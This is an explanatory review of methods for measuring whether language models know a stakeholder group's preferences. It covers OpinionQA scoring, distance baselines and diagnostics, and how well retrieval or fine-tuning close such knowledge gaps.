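# Retrieval and fine-tuning as remedies for language models that do not know a stakeholder group's preferences

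## What does it mean for a model not to know what a group wants, and how is that measured?

People use large language models to answer questions, give advice and draft arguments, often about matters in which a particular group has a stake, such as the members of a union or the residents of a country. The model may have very little information about what such a stakeholder group wants. Developers commonly try to fix this with retrieval, which finds text about the group and adds it to the model's input when it answers, or with fine-tuning, which trains the model further on such text. To judge either remedy, we first need to define what it means for a model to know a group's preferences and decide how to score it.

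*Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes a pilot project at the United Nations University that tested a talking avatar named Amina. The avatar plays a middle-aged woman in Metche, a camp in Chad whose residents are mostly Masalit people who fled the war in Darfur. It was meant to let aid workers ask questions when a real survey would be too slow or too dangerous. It uses an OpenAI language model and a collection of several dozen surveys, reports and articles about the refugees, plus folklore, religious texts, local news and diaspora forums. For each question, the system retrieves the passages that look most relevant, and the model uses them to write a reply.

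Albrecht asked Amina 20 questions from four surveys that were not in the collection, and counted 16 answers as correct. In one of the four incorrect answers, Amina said that it had gone to school in Sudan and that education was important for girls in its community, but 77% of the women in the survey had received no education.

Albrecht marked a reply correct if it agreed with the most common answer in the survey. He therefore marked the reply about schooling wrong, although nearly a quarter of the women could truthfully have given it. Amina's reply that it had borrowed money was correct because 58% of respondents had done so, and the score does not reflect the 42% who had not. Two of the correct replies contain the survey's own figure ("nearly 90 per cent" women and children), so that number had probably reached the system by another route. Most of the questions are also about circumstances,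 such as vaccination and breastfeeding, rather than wants. The question closest to priorities was whether education, nutrition or medical care was the biggest challenge for children. Amina chose education, and Albrecht marked this correct because 83% of the children had no access to school, but that is weak evidence of how their parents rank school against food. He calls the test a preliminary pilot, which is a fair description.

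### Where a model's information about a group comes from

A language model is first trained to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. Training adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is a base model. Post-training, which often uses people's ratings of the model's answers, then turns the base model into an assistant. Neither stage requires anyone to look up what a given group thinks. The model picks up whatever the text happens to contain, and some groups leave very little text.

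One reason a model may not know what a group wants is that little of its training text is in the group's language. Most training text comes from crawls of the web, and *Structural Silence* (2026) reports that Bengali has about 242 million native speakers, some 3% of humanity, but accounts for less than 0.5% of web content. Developers also filter web text before training, which can remove text about a group. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) examines what four such filters would remove from English web pages. Among sentences that at least one filter had flagged, a blocklist of sexual vocabulary caught 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators read a sample weighted towards cases where the automated systems disagreed, and they would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged.

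A model trained on little text about a group still produces an answer about it. Li, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Attributing Culture-Conditioned Generations to Pretraining Corpora*, traced this in OLMo-7B, a small open model whose training text anyone can search. They had it complete sentences about what a neighbour from each of 110 cultures probably eats or wears. For cultures that appear often in the training text, the model tended to name more foods and garments that documents tie to that culture. For some rare ones it named none, and gave generic items such as meat or a T-shirt instead. It also sometimes named items from another culture, such as a kimono for a Korean neighbour. These completions are equally fluent, so a reader who does not know the culture cannot easily tell them apart.

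Much of the text about a group can also come from people outside it. Web pages seldom record their author's race, gender or disability, so a page that contains the words "a blind person" may well have been written by a sighted person. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, argued that models will therefore tend to reproduce outsiders' ideas of a group. They tested this with 3,200 participants and four models, the strongest a mid-2023 version of GPT-4. The models answered as members of 16 US identity groups, and the researchers compared the answers with what actual members wrote about themselves and with what outsiders wrote when imitating them.

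When asked what life is like for the group in America, the persona with impaired vision gave answers significantly closer to the outsiders' answers in 18 of 24 comparisons, and the White persona did so in 23 of 24. When asked about immigration, GPT-4 in the persona with impaired vision mentioned that it could not see the crowds at the border. The effect disappeared in narrower tasks such as judging whether a message was offensive, where neither real identities nor personas made much difference.

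One can improve on this by changing the prompt or the model's weights. The prompt is all the text a model receives before it answers. A persona prompt, such as an instruction to answer as a Republican, names the group but adds no evidence about its preferences. Few-shot prompting adds a few worked examples, such as the group's answers to other questions. Retrieval, also called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), adds passages found by searching a collection or the web. None of these methods changes the weights. Fine-tuning does, so what the model learns about the group carries over to later prompts that don't include that information.

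### Preferences as shares, and three different tasks

Members of any sizeable group disagree. Suppose a union polls its members on a proposal for a four-day week, and 50% are in favour, 30% are undecided and 20% are against. Those three shares are the group's preference distribution on that question. A model that has learned only that the proposal is popular is missing the rest of the distribution, and a negotiator who relies on it will overlook the fifth of members who object.

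A measurement must also specify which group's shares it covers. In *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works, Wu and Bodhwani (2026) give a hypothetical in which two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question, and 80% of one group and 20% of the other say yes. A model that swaps the two groups' shares is badly wrong about both, but its overall figure of 50% is correct. Matching the overall shares for a country or a union is therefore weak evidence that a model is right about any group inside it.

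People ask models to do at least three things with a group's preferences. One is to predict what the group would say, such as how many members would vote for a four-day week. Most measurements concern this task because surveys provide answers to check the predictions against.

A model can also be asked to write in the group's voice. In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, the reporter asked an avatar named Amina how it came to be in the camp, and it described a terrifying escape from Al Junaynah in June 2023 and children to keep safe. The story is plausible, but it doesn't show how many women in Metche could tell one like it. A model may write such stories well while getting every percentage wrong, or get the percentages right and still fail to write a convincing letter from a member.

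The third task is to serve the group's interests, for instance by advising the union on what to bargain for. Predictions help with this but are not enough. Members can only choose among the options the poll offers, and they may not know what the employer could afford. A minority may also have far more to lose than the majority has to gain. Even more accurate predictions would not resolve who should speak for the group. Albrecht (2025), in *The role of AI Agents in humanitarian action*, reports that participants at a workshop on Amina objected that refugees can speak for themselves.

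### OpinionQA

The usual way of scoring prediction goes back to *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023). The paper introduced OpinionQA, a data set built from 1,498 multiple-choice questions in 15 polls of the Pew Research Center's panel of US adults, on topics from guns to automation. Pew also records party, age, religion, income and other traits, so the researchers could work out how each of 60 groups had answered.

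To get a distribution of answers from a model, the researchers showed it each question with lettered options and recorded the probability it gave each letter as the next token, rather than asking it for percentages. They then excluded the option to refuse and rescaled the remaining probabilities to sum to one. They did this with nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs, all long since superseded.

Default representativeness is how closely these probabilities match the real shares when the prompt contains the question and nothing about any group. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the US public as a whole than any of the models was. Post-training made the match worse in some cases. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the OpenAI base model davinci scored 0.77 with both very conservative and liberal respondents. The later text-davinci-003, which OpenAI had trained on human feedback, scored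 0.66 and 0.72 respectively. It typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option, and its answers were close to the most common views of liberals and moderates. Every model was a poor match for people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers.

Steerability is how well a model's answers match a group's after the prompt names the group. Santurkar and colleagues tested this for 22 groups on 500 contentious questions. They introduced the group in three ways: as the answer to an earlier survey question, as a short biography, or as an instruction to pretend to be a member of the group. For each question they kept whichever method produced the best match, which favors the models because choosing it requires the group's real answers. Even so, the gains were modest, and the models that had matched some groups better than others still did.

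These scores are now mostly of historical interest, but the method is still used. *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data* (Suh, Jahanparast et al., 2025) used about 500 OpinionQA questions to test models trained on other polls. *Population Fidelity* (da Silva, Lukk et al., 2026) compared distributions in much the same way for the multi-country World Values Survey and models as recent as GPT-5.6 Terra.

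OpenAI's interface to Terra gives no usable token probabilities, so da Silva and colleagues instead sampled complete answers and counted them. Token probabilities and counts of sampled answers can give different results for the same model, particularly for how much its answers differ between groups, and Wu and Bodhwani advise against treating the two methods as interchangeable.

The method has limits. OpinionQA covers only the United States. Santurkar and colleagues left open whether a model that matches a group on multiple-choice questions also matches it in the free text that most users see. They also asked developers not to treat the score as a target, since a model that matches a group perfectly will reproduce its prejudices.

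### The distance between two distributions

Survey options usually have an order, and a good measure should account for that order. If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" is less wrong than one that puts it all on "not at all", but many common measures of difference score the two as equally wrong. Santurkar and colleagues therefore chose the Wasserstein distance, which is the amount of probability that would have to move along the answer scale to turn the model's distribution into the group's, multiplied by how far it would have to move.

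For K ordered options the calculation is short. Let G(k) be the share of the group that chooses option k or any option before it, and M(k) the same for the model. Then

W = (1/(K − 1)) × the sum, for k = 1 to K − 1, of |G(k) − M(k)|

Dividing by K − 1 keeps W between 0 and 1, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 means the group and the model are at opposite ends of the scale.

In the union example, the group splits 50/30/20 across the three options, and a model predicts 20/30/50. The group's running totals are 0.5 and 0.8, and the model's are 0.2 and 0.5. Both pairs differ by 0.3, so the differences add up to 0.6, and W is half of that, 0.3. If better information changes the model's prediction to 40/30/30, its running totals become 0.4 and 0.7, and W falls to 0.1.

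Researchers scale this number differently, so figures from two studies are often not comparable. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) does not divide by K − 1, so the 0.3 would become 0.6. Santurkar and colleagues subtract the normalised distance from 1, so they would report 0.7, and higher scores are better.

W also includes error from every cause, while the knowledge gap is only the part that comes from lacking information about the group. A model with adequate information can still err, for example if post-training has led it to put nearly all its probability on one option.

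### What to compare a score with

Whether 0.1 is good depends on what value one could get without knowing anything about the group. The table gives several predictions for the same union members. The pooled baseline row uses a hypothetical national split of 45/30/25.

| Prediction | Shares (for / undecided / against) | W | Commonest answer right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20 / 30 / 50 | 0.30 | No |
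| Corrected model | 40 / 30 / 30 | 0.10 | Yes |
| Uniform guessing | 33 / 33 / 33 | 0.15 | Tie |
| Pooled baseline | 45 / 30 / 25 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Everyone in favour | 100 / 0 / 0 | 0.35 | Yes |

Uniform guessing gives every option the same share. It beats the original model here, which was worse than ignorant: it had the group backwards.

Sampling noise sets the other end of the scale. Surveys reach only some of a group's members, so two samples from the same group will differ. With 100 respondents in each, two samples of these union members would on average lie about 0.05 apart, which is therefore about the smallest distance one can expect to observe. For OpinionQA, Suh and colleagues report a distance of 0.178 for uniform guessing and 0.031 between samples of real respondents. A model that scores 0.10 on their scale is roughly halfway between the two.

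The pooled baseline gives every group the whole population's answers. It uses real survey data but no knowledge of the group, and it is much harder to beat than guessing because groups within a population tend to agree on a good deal. In the table it beats the corrected model, and a baseline of this kind matched or outdid 157 of the 164 model runs that da Silva and colleagues scored for accuracy. A low distance may therefore mean only that a model's answers are close to the general public's. A model has to do better than the pooled baseline to show that it has learned something about union members in particular.

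Many studies use a simpler measure, how often a model's top answer matches the group's. The last row of the table shows the problem with this. A model that predicts that every member favours the four-day week gets full marks, although half the members did not choose that answer and the prediction is the worst of the five by distance.

Checking answers person by person does not remove the problem. Ziaei scored models on 10,000 World Values Survey answers from individuals in 12 countries. GPT-4o, given a description of each respondent of about 60 words, matched 52.8% of the answers. Always choosing the most common answer to each question, regardless of the respondent, matched 52.6%. Choosing the most common answer in each respondent's country matched 63.2%, more than any model in the study, even though this method ignores disagreement within a country.

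Distance is the better measure, but a small distance can still hide a minority. Wu and Bodhwani describe a subgroup whose answers split 70/20/10 and a model that predicts 70/30/0. If the options have an order, W is only 0.05, half that of the corrected model above, even though the model leaves out the answer that a tenth of the group gave. It helps to check separately whether the model predicts zero for any answer that people gave.

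Another check is the spread retained, which is the standard deviation of the model's answers divided by that of the people's. Suppose the options are numbered 1 to 3, and the members split 50/0/50 while the model predicts 25/50/25. The average answer is 2 in both cases, but the standard deviations are 1 for the members and 0.71 for the model, so the model retains 0.71 of the spread. If it predicted the middle option for everyone, it would retain none. The aim is a value of 1, but reaching it doesn't prove the model is accurate. The original model in the table retains exactly 1, even though it got the union's preferences backwards.

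Free text has no numbered options, so researchers measure how much the answers differ in meaning. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) reports that five models wrote noticeably less varied self-descriptions for nonbinary personas than for male ones.

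## When is missing knowledge the real cause of a poor answer?

Retrieval and fine-tuning on a group's texts both give a model information, so neither is likely to fix an error that wasn't caused by missing information. Suppose the union asks a model what to bargain for, and the advice leaves out the four-day week that half the union's members want. The table gives four possible explanations and a test for each.

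| Cause | In the union example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | The model has no information about members' views on a four-day week. | It gets a direct question about those views wrong, and its advice improves when the prompt includes the poll. |
| Unused knowledge | It can state the members' views, but leaves them out when it writes advice. | It answers the direct question correctly without help, but its open-ended advice does not reflect the answer. |
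| Suppression | Post-training or the vendor's rules steer it away from taking sides in labour disputes. | The base model gives the answer and the post-trained model does not, or no wording or evidence produces it. |
| Low weight | It mentions the members' wish but puts the employer's costs first. | It reports the poll correctly, but its advice stays the same when the poll's figures are reversed. |

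A poor answer can have more than one cause. Suppression and low weight are also hard to tell apart, because post-training affects both what a model will say and how it ranks different people's wishes.

### Accounts that models leave out

Some omissions seem to come from missing facts. In *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) built ElephantBench, a set of 1,094 questions about little-known facts on which sources disagree. Models must answer from memory. The best of 32 models gave both accounts on 52.4% of the questions and only one on nearly all the others. Recall was more complete when the less common account appeared more often in web text, as one would expect if models often never learned that account.

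However, letting models reason for longer before answering also improved recall. Reasoning adds no new facts, so the models probably already contained some of the accounts they left out. The questions are about disputed facts rather than preferences, so this is only indirect evidence about stakeholder groups.

### Describing a group and simulating it

A model can also have information about a group's preferences and still answer badly on the group's behalf. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) tested this with five models, using 100 questions from OpinionQA, 100 from international surveys, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various well-known books. The groups were people from a given country, or Americans of a given party, sex or race.

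The researchers obtained each model's prediction for a group in up to three ways: asking it to state the percentage of the group choosing each option, asking it to write 30 answers as if sampling from the group, and reading its token probabilities for the options. They scored the predictions by total variation distance, the share of answers that would have to change to match the group's. Unlike the Wasserstein distance, this measure ignores how far apart the options are.

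| Model | Stated percentages | 30 written answers | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Opus | 0.226 | 0.325 | – |
| GPT-4 | 0.229 | 0.278 | 0.550 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.244 | 0.328 | 0.495 |
| Anthropic Haiku | 0.254 | 0.309 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.291 | 0.318 | 0.455 |

The token probabilities were less accurate than uniform guessing, which uses no knowledge of the group and scored 0.363, although the same models could state fairly good percentages. Writing out answers instead of stating percentages increased the error by between 9% (GPT-3.5) and 44% (Opus). Some of this increase is sampling noise, since even 30 draws from the group's real distribution would miss it by 0.115 on average. That noise may explain all of GPT-3.5's increase, but it is too small to explain Opus's.

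A model that can state the right percentages for a group but simulates the group badly doesn't have a knowledge gap. Meister and colleagues also ran a simpler test in which the prompt gave the probability that a biased coin lands heads, so the model had all the information it needed. Its token probabilities were still far off, while its stated percentages and written sequences of flips were much closer. Retrieving a poll would put the right figures in the prompt without making the model any better at sampling from them. Meister and colleagues recommend asking the model for the percentages and using a separate program to draw the samples.

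The models lacked some knowledge and also failed to use some of what they had. An error of 0.226 is closer to uniform guessing than to a perfect match. When the prompt included the group's real answers to five similar questions, every model except GPT-3.5 simulated the group more accurately than with a persona prompt alone. With only a persona prompt, simulated Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a book in 13% of their answers, compared with 33% for real Democrats. Including the real answers to similar questions made this gap much smaller.

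A model can also score well on stated percentages by guessing that answers are spread evenly over the options. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) asked OLMo-3.1-32B for percentages on World Values Survey questions without naming a country. Of the 66 countries and regions in the survey, Mongolia was the second-closest match to the model's answers, because Mongolians' answers happen to be spread almost evenly.

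When the prompt did name the country, stated percentages again scored better than token probabilities for all three models that Liu and colleagues tested. The two methods were about equally good at picking the group's most common answer, so the advantage was mostly in matching how the group's answers were spread across the options. But the methods picked different top answers on 37% of questions, so the most common answer is worth checking as well as the score.

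Later models also describe a group's answers more accurately than they simulate them. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, had GPT-4o answer 100 OpinionQA questions as each of 100 personas. The combined answers had an error of 0.46, compared with 0.22 when the model was asked once for the percentages. Much of the error came from repetition. In a smaller test, 57% of persona-question pairs produced the same answer all 50 times.

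*Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) compared base models with their post-trained versions on 59 questions about the economy. Post-training Olmo 3 32B reduced its error at stating percentages from 0.223 to 0.185, but raised its error at simulating people from 0.274 to 0.427. The model got worse at simulation, but probably not because it lost the information, since it got better at reporting it. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest error at stating percentages, 0.142, but the study did not test it at simulation. Newer models still give answers that vary too little. In *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), leading general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, retained only 53% to 70% of the spread in people's behaviour.

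### Facts that stay out of open-ended answers

Most users ask a model for text rather than percentages, and the text can omit a fact that the model gets right when asked directly. In *Knowing Is Not Telling*, Sun, Chen and Jiang (2026) tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-V3.2 on nine ethnic communities that live on both sides of China's south-western border. They asked yes-or-no questions about ties across the border, such as whether the Hani in China and the Akha in Thailand share a culture, and asked open questions about the same subjects in separate conversations. In one case, a model confirmed the connection between the Hani and Akha when asked directly but denied it in its open answer.

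Another model scored each open answer from 4 to 12 for how well it presented the community as one that crosses the border. If missing facts were the main problem, the scores should have been higher when the model had answered the direct question correctly. They averaged 8.50 in those cases and 8.35 in the others, a difference that chance could easily explain. Three other models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, also showed no significant difference.

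The language of the question mattered much more. In a separate count, 10.1% of GPT-5.1's English answers reduced a community to a single nation in some way, compared with 62.6% of DeepSeek's Chinese answers.

This design is easy to copy for a group's preferences. It would be improved by including some direct questions whose right answer is no, because a model can pass a yes-or-no question by guessing or by tending to agree.

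### Naming the group

A persona prompt is another test for unused knowledge. It adds no evidence, so if it improves the answers, the model must already have had some relevant information. In *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026) tried this with 31 World Values Survey questions and two small open models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B. Each model answered for about 2,300 Americans, once with a description of the person and once without. The descriptions covered up to eight traits, such as age, income and religion, and the prompts were otherwise identical.

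The descriptions made almost no difference overall. Llama matched 37.0% of people's real answers without them and 36.6% with them, and Qwen went from 39.1% to 39.8%. Random guessing would match 27.3%. Accuracy in particular subgroups changed more, and in both directions:

| Subgroup | Llama: without → with persona | Qwen: without → with persona |
|---|---|---|
| Never had a job | 39.2% → 30.6% | 38.1% → 35.6% |
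| Aged 50–59 | 37.4% → 36.0% | 39.7% → 39.4% |
| Jewish | 37.3% → 36.8% | 40.4% → 39.8% |
| Buddhist | 34.7% → 36.0% | 40.9% → 38.3% |
| Unemployed | 34.7% → 36.5% | 36.9% → 39.2% |
| Lowest education level | 32.9% → 36.2% | 33.7% → 36.1% |

The biggest changes tended to be in small subgroups. There were only 27 Buddhists and 45 people at the lowest education level, and each model answered once per person and question, so some of these changes may be due to chance. Still, with Llama, accuracy for people who had never had a job fell by almost nine points, which the overall figures would not have shown.

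The result doesn't show that the models lacked facts about these groups, because this kind of prompt may have failed to bring out what the models knew. Age, income and religion also leave much of a person's opinions undetermined, so even a well-informed model might gain little from being given them. A persona prompt that helps is evidence that the model had knowledge it wasn't using, but it is hard to infer the cause when the prompt fails.

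### What fine-tuning installs

Fine-tuning on a group's writing could teach a model facts or the group's typical way of responding. In *Community-Aligned Behavior Under Uncertainty*, Gerard, Chang and Volkova (2025) tried to separate the two by removing the facts. They used posts by Russian and Ukrainian military bloggers and by conservative and liberal Twitter users in the United States. They adapted models to each community either by fine-tuning them on posts written before a given event or by telling them in the prompt which community to speak for.

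The researchers then suppressed what the models knew about the event. They identified the attention modules (parts of the network that pass information between tokens) whose output was most closely related to the event, and weakened them while the models were running. Afterwards, the models appeared unable to recall the event when tested with direct questions, fill-in-the-blank tests and reworded questions.

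Next they gave the models short, anonymised descriptions of the event. One prompt about the massacre of civilians in Bucha, for instance, mentioned alleged crimes by Russian troops in an unnamed Ukrainian town. Classifiers sorted the replies by how they handled the uncertain report, for example by disputing it, looking for another explanation or asking for evidence.

The adapted models still responded much as their own community had. Unadapted models and models adapted to the opposing community were much further from the real mix of responses. The adapted models were also more consistent. Across five replies to the same prompt, their responses had an entropy below 0.7 bits, compared with more than 1.2 bits for the controls. Entropy is zero when all five replies are of the same kind.

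This suggests that fine-tuning can teach a model how a community tends to respond, and that the model then applies this to events it knows nothing about. But models that had only received an instruction in the prompt also kept the stance, so they must have learned much of it before any fine-tuning. Gerard and colleagues also removed only knowledge of the event, so a model that has learned that Russian military bloggers tend to dispute Western reports still knows something about the community. They acknowledge that they can't guarantee they removed all the event facts.

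A model fine-tuned on posts by the union's members might therefore sound convincingly like the union when responding to a new pay offer, even without having the terms of the offer. Those terms would still need to be in its prompt, and its tone would not be evidence that they were.

### Can a vendor's training put an answer out of reach?

Park (2026) argues in *Behavioural feasible set* that better information sometimes can't help because the vendor's training has ruled out the answer. An organisation can change the prompt or add retrieved documents, but it cannot change the training. Park calls the recommendations that remain possible the behavioural feasible set.

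Suppose a model chooses between options A and B, and recommends B in a share p₀ of its answers to a neutral prompt. Park assumes that the vendor's training limits how far any other prompt can move that share. He measures the movement by Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, and calls the limit κ. For a model that starts out favouring B to favour A instead, the limit must satisfy

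κ ≥ −½ ln(4p₀(1 − p₀))

If the model recommends B 90% of the time by default, κ must be at least 0.51 for a prompt to overturn that default. At 99%, κ must be at least 1.61. The more firmly training has fixed the default, the larger κ must be.

Park tested this with 20 business dilemmas. In one, contamination at a food plant is below the legal limit but rising, and the company can keep producing (A) or stop and find the source (B). He then added pressure towards A from shareholders, a financial crisis or competitors, and drew 50 answers for each version. Counting only dilemmas in which the model had favoured B to begin with, the pressure changed the majority recommendation in these cases:

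| Model | Recommendation changed |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 20 of 30 (67%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, post-trained | 5 of 57 (9%) |
| GPT-5-mini | 15 of 60 (25%) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1 of 60 (2%) |

The comparison between the two Llama models shows that post-training made recommendations harder to change. But the base model chose B only 58% of the time on average in the dilemmas that counted, so it had little preference to overturn. Some firmness is desirable. A model that still recommends finding the source of contamination after hearing about competitors may be giving good advice.

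The results do not show that retrieval would fail. Park's added prompts were brief statements of pressure, not retrieved documents. A laboratory report showing that the contamination readings came from a faulty instrument would give the model a reason to change its answer, which the threat of bankruptcy does not. The argument requires that no prompt could change the recommendation, but the experiment shows only that these prompts did not. Nobody can observe κ directly, so Park infers it from the model's behaviour. If a longer prompt did change the recommendation, one could conclude only that κ was larger than it had seemed.

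The argument that training, rather than missing knowledge, causes poor answers is most plausible on topics where vendors train models most heavily. Neither GPT-5-mini nor Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its recommendation in any dilemma about physical safety or honesty, but GPT-5-mini did so in 78% of cases about the welfare of third parties. Park also left Gemini out of the study because it refused to answer many of the dilemmas, and retrieval may well not help when a model refuses. Such limits might affect answers about a patient group's wish for access to an unapproved drug, but are unlikely to affect answers about a wish for a four-day week.

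### When the model knows but gives little weight

Park's other experiment gives better evidence that a model can be given a group's preferences and still rank that group low. He asked the two Llama models to rank five stakeholders in eight business decisions, and stated in the prompt what each stakeholder wanted. In a decision about cutting costs, for example, employees asked the firm to avoid layoffs and protect benefits, while shareholders asked for aggressive cuts.

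The base model ranked shareholders first in 69% of its answers and customers first in 8%. The post-trained model ranked shareholders first in 28% and customers first in 42%. Both models had the same information, so the difference must come from how they weighed it. The rankings of the five groups were about as lopsided after post-training as before. Retrieving the employees' request would have added nothing, since it was already in the prompt. Evidence about how many employees would lose their jobs might have moved them up the ranking, but Park did not test that.

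There is no correct ranking to compare these answers with. The people responsible for the decision have to judge how much the employees' wishes should count, and more data about employees won't settle that.

### A diagnostic procedure

Before building a retrieval system or fine-tuning a model, a practitioner can use a few prompts to check why the model answers poorly. This requires questions for which the group's real answers are available, preferably including some on which the group differs from the general public.

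1. **Ask for the percentages.** Give the model no evidence about the group, and compare its figures with the real ones, the pooled baseline and uniform guessing. Count it as doing well only if it beats the pooled baseline.
2. **Put the real figures in the prompt and repeat the original task.** If the answer improves and the model did badly in step 1, missing facts are the likely cause, and retrieval or fine-tuning is worth trying.
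3. **If the model did well in step 1, ask it to state the group's views before it does the task.** Leave out the real figures this time. If the answer improves, the model had knowledge that it wasn't using, and a better prompt may be enough. If the task is to simulate many members, draw the answers from the stated percentages with ordinary software.
4. **If the answer is still poor with the real figures in the prompt, reverse them.** If the answer changes to match, the model is using the evidence and the problem lies elsewhere, perhaps in the instructions. If it doesn't change, suspect suppression or low weight.
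5. **Ask for the strongest case for what the group wants.** A refusal or an evasive reply under several wordings suggests suppression, and a model from another vendor may do better. If the model makes the case well but still ranks the group's wishes low, tell it explicitly what priority they should have.

Run each prompt many times and vary the wording, since a single reply may not be typical. Check the results for subgroups as well.

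## How does retrieval supply a group's preferences, and how much does it help?

If a model's advice improves once the union's poll is in its prompt, the model probably lacked facts, and someone has to supply them every time a member asks a question. Retrieval automates this by having a program search a collection of texts and add what it finds to the prompt. The model can use a new poll the same day the union adds it to the collection. But the model gets only the passages the program finds, and each step of this process can fail.

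### From a collection to an answer

Someone first has to collect the material. For a union, this could include survey tables, interviews, its public comments on proposed regulations, and web pages. A survey table gives the share of members who hold each view. An interview gives one member's reasons, and a public comment gives the position the union's officers chose to argue. If nothing in the collection mentions the four-day week, no later step can supply the union's views on it. A collection can also cover some groups much more than others. *Towards Geo-Culturally Grounded LLM Generations* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Kinney and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection about the world's national cultures. In two of its sources, about a fifth to a quarter of the entries concerned the United States.

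The program then splits the documents into passages and indexes them. Splitting can separate a figure from the details needed to interpret it. For example, a passage may say that 50% were in favour, while the question, the date and the number of respondents are in the passage before it. Some systems have a language model summarise the documents first. This saves space, but the summary can turn "50% for, 20% against" into "members support a four-day week".

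Next, the program turns the user's question into a search query. "What should we bargain for?" shares almost no words with a poll on working hours, so many systems have a language model rewrite the question before searching. Rewriting can lose clues about which group the user means, such as dialect. *M4-RAG* (2026), a multilingual benchmark that labels regional dialects such as Argentine and Mexican Spanish, notes that finding the right cultural material often depends on recognising the query's dialect.

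The program ranks passages by how well they fit the query. Keyword methods, of which BM25 is the best known, count the query's words in each passage and give rare words more weight. Embedding methods use a neural network to turn each text into a vector, a long list of numbers, such that texts with similar meanings get vectors that point in similar directions. The usual score is the cosine similarity of the query's vector q and the passage's vector p:

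sim(q, p) = (q · p) / (|q| |p|)

The cosine similarity of two embedding vectors equals 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. An embedding search can match "shorter hours" to "four-day week", which a keyword search would miss. Both methods rank passages mainly by topic, regardless of who wrote them, so an employer's article against the four-day week may rank above the members' own poll.

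Some systems then ask a language model to check each passage and drop any it judges irrelevant, such as one about a different union. This check can't add passages that the search missed.

Finally, the program inserts the surviving passages into the prompt and the model answers. The answer may not reflect the full range of a group's views, even if the passages do. In *Culinary Crossroads*, Hu, Morales-Garzón and colleagues studied systems that adapt recipes to another country's cuisine. They found that models relied on a small part of the retrieved text and produced similar recipes even when the retrieved ones varied. If the same happened with interviews, a system could retrieve ten members' views and keep repeating one of them. According to *PICACO*, models also struggle to reconcile several conflicting values in one prompt, such as stimulation and tradition.

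### Cultural facts from a knowledge base and from the web

Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested how much the choice of collection matters. Their knowledge base combined four existing data sets about national cultures: CultureAtlas, Cube, CultureBank and SeeGULL (a catalogue of stereotypes). They used it with three small models, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and OLMo 2 7B, both with and without a relevance check. They compared it with a Google service that runs the question through Google Search and passes the results to the model. Only Gemini was tested with web search, because the service didn't work with the other two models.

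They scored the models on two benchmarks of cultural knowledge, BLEnD and NORMAD. From BLEnD they used about 34,000 multiple-choice questions about everyday life in ten countries, including Ethiopia, Iran, Mexico and the United States. NORMAD has about 2,600 short stories, each with a question about whether a character's behaviour is socially acceptable in a given country. In one version, the prompt also states the value the character should follow.

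Web search gave Gemini its best scores on both. On BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia, Gemini scored 60.3% without retrieval, 62.9% with the best knowledge-base setting and 74.2% with web search. One question asked for Ethiopia's most popular sports team and offered "coffee", LG Twins, Persepolis and Real Madrid. Gemini chose Real Madrid without retrieval, but with web search it correctly chose "coffee", which stands for the Ethiopian Coffee Sport Club.

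The knowledge base had mixed effects. On BLEnD, it helped GPT-4o mini, but OLMo did as well without retrieval as with the best knowledge-base setting. On NORMAD, passages checked for relevance helped GPT-4o mini when the prompt named only the country. When the prompt also stated the value to follow, GPT-4o mini did best without retrieval, perhaps because the prompt already contained the most useful information.

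Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues traced the failures to the collection, which lacked many of the facts, and to the search, which often found passages that matched only the country or only the situation. The relevance check only partly solved this. A correct answer after retrieval also doesn't prove that the retrieved text contained it. With some knowledge-base settings, the model answered the question about the Ethiopian team correctly although no retrieved passage mentioned the club. In one of these settings, the only passage was about Ethiopian sport in general, which may have steered the model away from foreign teams.

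With web search, Gemini also chose stereotyped answers considerably more often in a third test. Each of the roughly 4,600 questions described a person by a trait, such as being "a fighter", and the model had to identify the person's nationality. One of the four options matched a common stereotype, but the only correct answer was that the model was unsure. Gemini did best on this test without retrieval. The increase in stereotyping is a concern for any group that outsiders write about more than its own members do.

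The researchers also tested longer answers. They turned ten of the benchmark questions into requests for a story set in each country, and had Gemini write stories without retrieval, with the knowledge base and with web search. Nine raters from each of the ten countries scored how culturally informed the stories were, from 0 to 4. The scores didn't differ significantly by method (F = 0.18, p = 0.827) or by country. F compares the differences between the methods' average scores with the differences expected by chance, and a value near or below 1 indicates no effect.

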